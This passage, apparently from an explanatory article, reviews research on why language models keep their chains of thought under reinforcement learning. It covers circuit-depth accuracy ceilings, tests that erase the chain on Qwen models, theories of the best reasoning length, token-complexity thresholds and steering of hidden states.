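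A chain of thought suits this method because the model can write one running product per token, with one forward pass for each. Within a single pass, information can go through only as many sequential steps as the network has layers. A longer prompt gives the network more positions to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

The network could also combine neighbouring pairs of rotations at the same time, rather than working from left to right, and then combine the results in pairs. This takes three rounds for 8 rotations instead of seven steps, and seven rounds for 128. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, though slowly, while the number of layers stays the same.

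Some products don't need even these rounds. If each element of the list is a number of minutes to add on a clock, the order doesn't matter and the network can get the total by counting.

### The ceiling of a task

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, turn this argument into a limit on accuracy. They treat a forward pass as a circuit of simple logic gates, including gates that can count, arranged in a fixed number of layers. Running the network a fixed number of times still gives a circuit of fixed depth, which they call shallow. The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that any such circuit can reach on random inputs $x$ of length $n$:

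$$\text{ceiling}_n = \max_{C}\ \Pr\big[C(x) = y(x)\big]$$

Here $y(x)$ is the correct answer and $C$ ranges over circuits of depth at most $a$ and size at most $n^b$. Both $a$ and $b$ have to stay fixed as $n$ grows, because at any single length a large enough circuit could store all the answers in a table, and the ceiling would be 100% for every task.

The ceiling on accuracy is 100% for adding minutes on a clock. For $A_5$, a group with 60 elements that describes the rotations of a dodecahedron, the ceiling on long random lists is 1/60, which is no better than guessing. For $S_5$, the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, a shallow circuit can do better than guessing but stays far below 100%. It can count how many rearrangements in the list are odd, which rules out half of the possible answers and raises accuracy from 1/120 to 1/60.

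The ceiling also depends on which inputs are common. If nearly every element in a typical $A_5$ list leaves the object where it is, a shallow circuit can find the few that move it and combine them. The same rule can therefore require a chain of thought on one dataset but not on another.

He and colleagues prove three theorems that apply to every transformer, however it was trained:

- **Necessity.** If filler, a copy of the question or any other text that doesn't depend on the chain's content replaces the chain, accuracy is at most the ceiling.
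- **Depth.** No shallow circuit can write the chain of a model that beats the ceiling, or even a close imitation of it.
- **Locality.** A single forward pass reads the answer off the finished chain, so all the work that needs many successive steps takes place in the chain.

To prove the second theorem, let $\eta$ be the most that the probability of any set of chains can differ between the real chains and the imitation, averaged over inputs. Replacing the real chains with the imitation lowers accuracy by at most $\eta$. The whole procedure is then shallow, because a shallow circuit produces the chain, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. If the model scores 90% with the real chains and the ceiling is 30%, then $\eta$ must be at least 0.6.

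In the two-route model, training can't raise direct-answer accuracy $d$ above the ceiling. With a length penalty of $c$, reasoning therefore always earns more reward than a direct answer when $r - c$ is above the ceiling. For $A_5$ with $r = 1$, a direct answer could earn more only if the penalty exceeded 0.98.

The theorems show that a model can't lose its chain and keep an accuracy above the ceiling. They don't guarantee that it will keep the chain, as the collapse under Bian and colleagues' harshest penalty showed. A chain of fixed length faces the same limit, because a fixed number of passes is still shallow. On $A_5$, He and colleagues conjecture that the chain has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the list.

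### Tests on small transformers

He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on these products. On $A_5$, models that wrote the running products were right every time for lists of up to 128 elements. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected by chance.

Reinforcement learning didn't remove the models' need for a chain. The researchers took models that had only partly learned to write the chain for lists of 32 elements and trained them with GRPO, PPO or a related algorithm, using a correctness reward. The models then scored 71% to 80% with their chains and 1.4% to 1.9% without them. An earlier attempt had started from models that were already perfect at the task, so every rollout earned the same reward and training didn't change them.

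The researchers also trained models without a chain to see how far one pass can get. They trained each model to output the product so far at every position in the list, so it had a correct target for every intermediate result. Even with these targets, a model with two layers could follow only about the first 8 elements of an $A_5$ list. A model with four layers followed about 30, and one with eight followed about 110, so each doubling of the layers nearly quadrupled this length. A deep network can therefore get through a fairly long list in one pass, but any given network has a limit.

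Models trained to write only every second running product, or products at wider intervals, stayed at chance, and only models that wrote every product succeeded. He and colleagues conclude that a chain helps only when its length grows with the input. But a chain with every second product also grows with the input, and each step combines just two new elements with the previous product, which should be easy for a four-layer network that can follow 30. The models therefore seem to have had trouble learning the chain. In the parity experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues, models did learn chains that skipped every other step, though much later than full ones.

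### Erasing the chains of open models

He and colleagues then tested Qwen3-32B and three models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. After each model wrote its chain in the thinking block, the researchers replaced the chain with filler, closed the block and made the model state its final answer at once. On MATH-500, the four models' accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025.

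Keeping only the first part of the chain helped about as often as that part already contained the answer. Given the first half of its chain, Qwen3-32B solved 33% of the AIME 2024 problems, and that half contained the answer for 38% of them. So the model usually hadn't settled on the answer long before writing it, though we would expect it to have done so if the chain were vestigial. Shuffling the sentences of the complete chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, since the chain still contained the sentence with the answer.

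The researchers also trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on mathematics, using either a correctness reward or a random one, and tested 22 saved versions on MATH-500. They excluded three whose forced answers did not depend on the chain's contents. In the other 19, filler lowered accuracy by 29 to 66 points, and in the six trained with the correctness reward, by 37 to 66 points.

These versions also give a rough check on whether training moves the reasoning into the forward pass, and neither model shows any sign of learning to do without its chain. With filler, Qwen3-8B scored 26.6% after 45 steps of correctness training and 18.8% after 255, while Qwen3-4B scored 25.8% after 25 steps and 20.5% after 425.

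### What the erasure tests leave open

A drop in accuracy after erasure shows that this model needed its chain, but not that every model would. He and colleagues posed the rotation problem in words to Qwen3 models, with lists of 4 to 16 rotations. On four $A_5$ rotations, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time with its chain and near chance with filler. With filler, it also fell to near chance on the clock problem, where the ceiling is 100%. The researchers had expected almost no drop there and report that they were wrong. The model worked through the list step by step even when a shortcut existed, and it had no other method when those steps were removed.

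The theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, while a contest problem has a fixed length and perhaps a dozen steps that depend on one another. A network with many layers might complete those steps in one pass. The $A_5$ ceiling also rests on a conjecture about circuits that was unproved when the paper appeared in September 2026, although the small transformers behaved as the conjecture predicts.

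Nobody knows how many ordinary mathematics problems a model could solve in a single pass. The four open models kept 13% to 33% of MATH-500 after erasure, but Qwen4-Max's forced score on a sample of the same problems was about 84%. Even if some of those answers were memorized, an answer recalled in one pass still counts. The large losses on MATH-500 therefore show only what these four models can do, and can't establish that the problems are impossible to solve in a single pass.

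### Answers that training can't find

The models that He and colleagues trained without a chain give unusually clear evidence for the second reason. The table compares two ways of training them on lists of 128 elements. In one, the network received the running product as a target at every position, and in the other it received only the final answer. $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$ is another group with 60 elements. The order of multiplication matters in this group, but a shallow circuit can still compute every product.

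| Task | Chance | Ceiling | Target at every position | Final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on a clock | 1.7% | 100% | About 100% | Chance |
| $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$ | 1.7% | 100% | 25% | Chance |
| $A_5$ | 1.7% | 1.7% | Chance | Chance |
| Parity | 50% | 100% | Nearly 100% in most runs | Chance |

On the clock problem and on parity, the network can learn to compute the answer in a single pass, but only if it sees the intermediate results. With $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$, even seeing them wasn't enough. The models learned the part of the product that doesn't depend on the order of multiplication, which leaves four possible answers, and guessed among them.

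The last column is the one that resembles reinforcement learning. A correctness reward provides no intermediate targets, and it doesn't even reveal the right answer when the model gets it wrong. If direct answers start at chance and nothing in training improves them, $r - d$ stays large and the model goes on reasoning, although a better set of parameters exists. (The parity result also depends on the network's numerical precision. If each number in the network has a fixed number of bits, one pass can't compute the parity of long lists at all.)

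Limited training data could have a similar effect on ordinary questions. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat answering as a choice among $m$ options. They estimate that error grows in proportion to $m^{2/k}$, where $k$ is roughly the number of independent ways the inputs vary. A chain of thought replaces one large choice with several small ones, whose errors add up.

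When $k = 2$, the error is proportional to $m$. Choosing directly among 64 answers has an error of 64 units, while two successive choices among 8 have a total error of 8 + 8 = 16, and three choices among 4 have 12. With only four possible answers, splitting the choice doesn't help, because two choices between 2 have the same total error as one choice among 4. For larger $k$, splitting a choice among four increases the error. In general, the best number of options per step is $e^{k/2}$, and splitting the task further increases the total error.

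This fits the cases in which reasoning helped little, such as loan decisions and some image classification. The argument compares estimates of error and doesn't prove anything about a particular model. Still, it gives a reason, unrelated to the number of layers, for keeping a chain of reasoning: the model has seen too few examples to learn the large choice well.

### Why the best chain is neither long nor absent

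Both reasons explain why a chain survives, but neither requires it to be long. In *When More Is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues derive the best length from a simple trade-off. Suppose a problem contains $T$ additions and the model solves it in $N$ steps, each with $T/N$ additions. Two things can go wrong at each step:

- The model may pick out the wrong piece of the problem to work on. This has probability $T/C$, where $C$ is the size of the hardest problem in its training. Long problems make it more likely.
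- The model may work out the piece incorrectly. This has probability $T/(NM)$, where $M$ stands for the model's ability. Larger steps make it more likely, and a more able model makes it less so.

The final answer is right only if every step is, so accuracy is proportional to

$$A(N) = \left[\left(1-\frac{T}{C}\right)\left(1-\frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N$$

Adding steps makes each one easier, because $T/(NM)$ shrinks. But it also raises the bracket to a higher power, and the first factor doesn't improve to make up for this. When both error rates are small, setting the slope of $\ln A(N)$ to zero gives approximately

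$$N^* \approx \frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\frac{TC}{2}}$$

The best number of steps rises with the difficulty $T$ and falls with the ability $M$. The next table gives the results of the exact formula for invented values, with $C = 500$.

| Steps | $T=10$, $M=20$ | $T=20$, $M=20$ | $T=20$, $M=40$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 0% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.0% | **51.8%** |
| 3 | **54.5%** | 26.2% | 51.2% |
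| 4 | 54.1% | **26.9%** | 49.8% |
| 5 | 53.4% | 26.7% | 48.1% |
| 10 | 48.9% | 23.2% | 39.8% |

Doubling the difficulty raises the best number of steps from three to four, and then doubling the model's ability lowers it to two. The number of steps doesn't double with the number of additions because the best steps are also larger on harder problems. Some reasoning remains on the hard problem because answering in one step fails completely there (middle column), while on the easier problem it loses only a few points.

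The formula assumes that a single mistake ruins the answer. But a reasoning model can check its steps and correct mistakes, so extra steps may do less harm in practice than the formula implies.

Measurements on real models agree with its direction. Wu, Wang and colleagues sampled 60 solutions of varied length to each of 30 hard MATH problems. The most accurate length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter one. For the smallest model, the best length was also greater on harder problems. The exact best lengths are uncertain because the 60 solutions were spread over many lengths, with only a few at each.

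Nadgir and colleagues dispute the link between difficulty and the length of reasoning. In their theory, the maximum benefit of reasoning depends on the number of possible answers and on $k$, so a problem can be difficult without needing a long chain. The two theories differ partly in their definitions of difficulty. In the arithmetic model, a harder problem has more operations by definition, so there is more to divide into steps. A question can also be hard because the model has seen few similar ones, and dividing it further won't necessarily help.

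### Reinforcement learning and the best length

Wu, Wang and colleagues model each reasoning length as an option with a fixed accuracy. They prove that exact gradient updates with small enough steps converge to the most accurate length.

This was tested on a small GPT-2 model trained on sums with 24 additions, with equal proportions of solutions at each of five lengths. Its accuracy was 96% with 5 steps, 95% with 6, 94% with 8, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. As predicted, over 40 updates of PPO with a correctness reward, the model increasingly used 5 steps, the most accurate length. But this was also the shortest length, so the result doesn't show whether training favored accuracy or brevity.

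They also ran the LeetCode experiment that shortened Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses. They used GRPO on about 2,000 problems without a length penalty, and accuracy rose over the 500 steps as the responses shrank. They attribute the shortening to the model becoming more capable, which lowered its optimal response length. If the run used GRPO's usual division by response length, that may also have contributed.

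Wu, Wang and colleagues call this a "simplicity bias" of reinforcement learning in their preprint. In the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026, they instead describe training as calibrating the length of reasoning, which fits the wider evidence better. A model that starts with chains that are too short should lengthen them, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did, and one that starts with very long chains should shorten them, as DeepScaleR-Preview did. Training can also miss the right length, as it did with Nohara and colleagues' unpenalized Qwen3-4B-Base.

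The base model's earlier training also matters. A six-layer model that Wu, Wang and colleagues trained only on solutions of the best length was more accurate than a nine-layer model trained on mixed lengths.

### When depth works against the chain

*Boule or Baguette?* (2026) found that a chain of reasoning helped less on some logic problems that needed more steps. The study compared Qwen2.5-Coder models that write out their reasoning with ones that predict the answer directly. Reasoning mostly did better on broad, shallow sets of problems, which are varied but need few steps. On narrow, deep sets, direct prediction did better, by as much as 50 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model on one set.

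In a summary for Harvard's Kempner Institute (2026), two of the researchers suggest that long traces dilute the information needed for the right answer. Accumulated errors would have the same effect. If the problems in a set are all alike, a model may learn a pattern that gives the answer without the steps, so it could reach high accuracy without written reasoning even on a task that nominally has many steps.

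Reasoning can lose most of its benefit even when a problem has no shortcut. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on $A_5$ rotations fell from 62% on lists of four to 4% on lists of sixteen, close to the 2% it scored with filler instead of reasoning. A correctness reward would therefore strongly favour reasoning on the short lists but hardly at all on the long ones.

### The fewest tokens that will do

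Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tried to measure how short the remaining chain could be. They used 31 prompts, such as "be concise", "only use numbers or equations" and word limits, and recorded which responses to each question were right. On one MATH-500 problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right with almost every prompt that led to more than about 53 tokens and wrong with the others.

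They call this threshold the question's token complexity. The hypothesis is that a response of $t$ tokens to question $i$ is right exactly when $t \ge \tau_i$, where $\tau_i$ depends on both the model and the question. With the best threshold for each question, this rule correctly classified between 90% and 97% of the responses as right or wrong. These percentages somewhat overstate how well the hypothesis holds, because the researchers fitted each threshold to the same responses that they then classified, and because any question that a model always gets right, or always gets wrong, fits perfectly.

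The style of the reasoning chain mattered much less than its length. The table shows some of GPT-4o's results on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Only give the final answer | 42% | 10 |
| Do not use proper grammar | 79% | 189 |
| Only use numbers or equations | 79% | 222 |
| Be concise | 80% | 415 |
| Think step by step | 81% | 586 |

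Removing two thirds of the usual reasoning chain lowered accuracy by two points, but removing the rest lowered it by another 37. Lee and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o could keep its best accuracy on MATH-500 with an average of 172 tokens instead of 635 if it used only the minimum needed for each question.

A threshold like this would explain why length penalties often shorten a chain without removing it. Above $\tau_i$, a shorter response earns a higher reward. Below it, the answer is wrong, and a penalty like Arora and Zanette's still gives any correct response a higher reward than a wrong one. The highest-reward response on a hard problem would then have about $\tau_i$ tokens.

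The threshold depends on the model and the prompt as well as the problem. These minimums are for 2024 models under particular prompts, and training can lower them by teaching a model to do more in each step. Lee and colleagues did not find the decline in accuracy at great lengths that Wu, Wang and colleagues describe, but their longest responses averaged only a few hundred tokens and may have been too short for extra steps to reduce accuracy.

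### Altering one hidden state

A recent experiment seems to challenge the idea that a model needs much of a chain at all. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, changed a single hidden state, meaning one layer's activations at one token. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both instruction-tuned, on 25 tasks that included GSM8K and much of BIG-Bench Hard. The method has four steps:

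1. The model answers a question with a chain of thought, and the researchers save its hidden states at a late layer.
2. They give the model the same question with an instruction to answer directly. They replace the last hidden state of this prompt with one of the saved states and check whether the answer is now correct, repeating this for every saved state.
3. They average the states that led to a correct answer, $c^+$, and those that didn't, $c^-$, and compute the direction $c^+ - 0.5\,c^-$.
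4. They rotate the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point in this direction, once, and let the model respond.

| | Llama: accuracy | Llama: tokens | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46% | 1 | 52% | 1 |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 197 | 77% | 245 |
| Direct prompt, rotated state | 85% | 19 | 86% | 19 |

The rotated models were more accurate than the same models with a full chain, and they used about a tenth of the tokens. But each direction comes from the chain for the same question, so the model has already done the reasoning once, and the saved states may contain its results. The accuracy gain therefore doesn't show that the models didn't need the chain. It is also consistent with the necessity theorem, which covers only replacements that don't depend on the chain's content.

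The directions also depend on the correct answer, which the researchers used to sort the states, so part of what a direction contributes may be the answer itself. In one result that suggests this, rotating towards $c^-$ gave Llama an average accuracy of 9%. At least six of the 25 tasks have yes-or-no or true-or-false answers, and guessing on those while getting every other task wrong would give an average of 12%. The rotation must therefore often have steered the model to the wrong option or kept it from giving a usable answer.

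When the researchers averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, the benefit vanished, and accuracy was 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen. So they had not found a general way to make the models solve problems without reasoning.

The rotated Llama model still wrote out steps where it had to calculate, even with a direction built from a finished chain and the known answer. It wrote 3 tokens on true-or-false logic expressions, 39 on GSM8K and 55 on a harder arithmetic task, compared with 179 and 140 on the last two with its usual chain. On those two tasks, it kept calculations such as "$21 + $50 = $71" but left out the surrounding prose.

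Reinforcement learning could reinforce such terse reasoning if the model sometimes produced it without help. Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest training a model to find the right direction from the question alone. They first tried a separate program that predicted the direction from the direct prompt, but it did not change accuracy.
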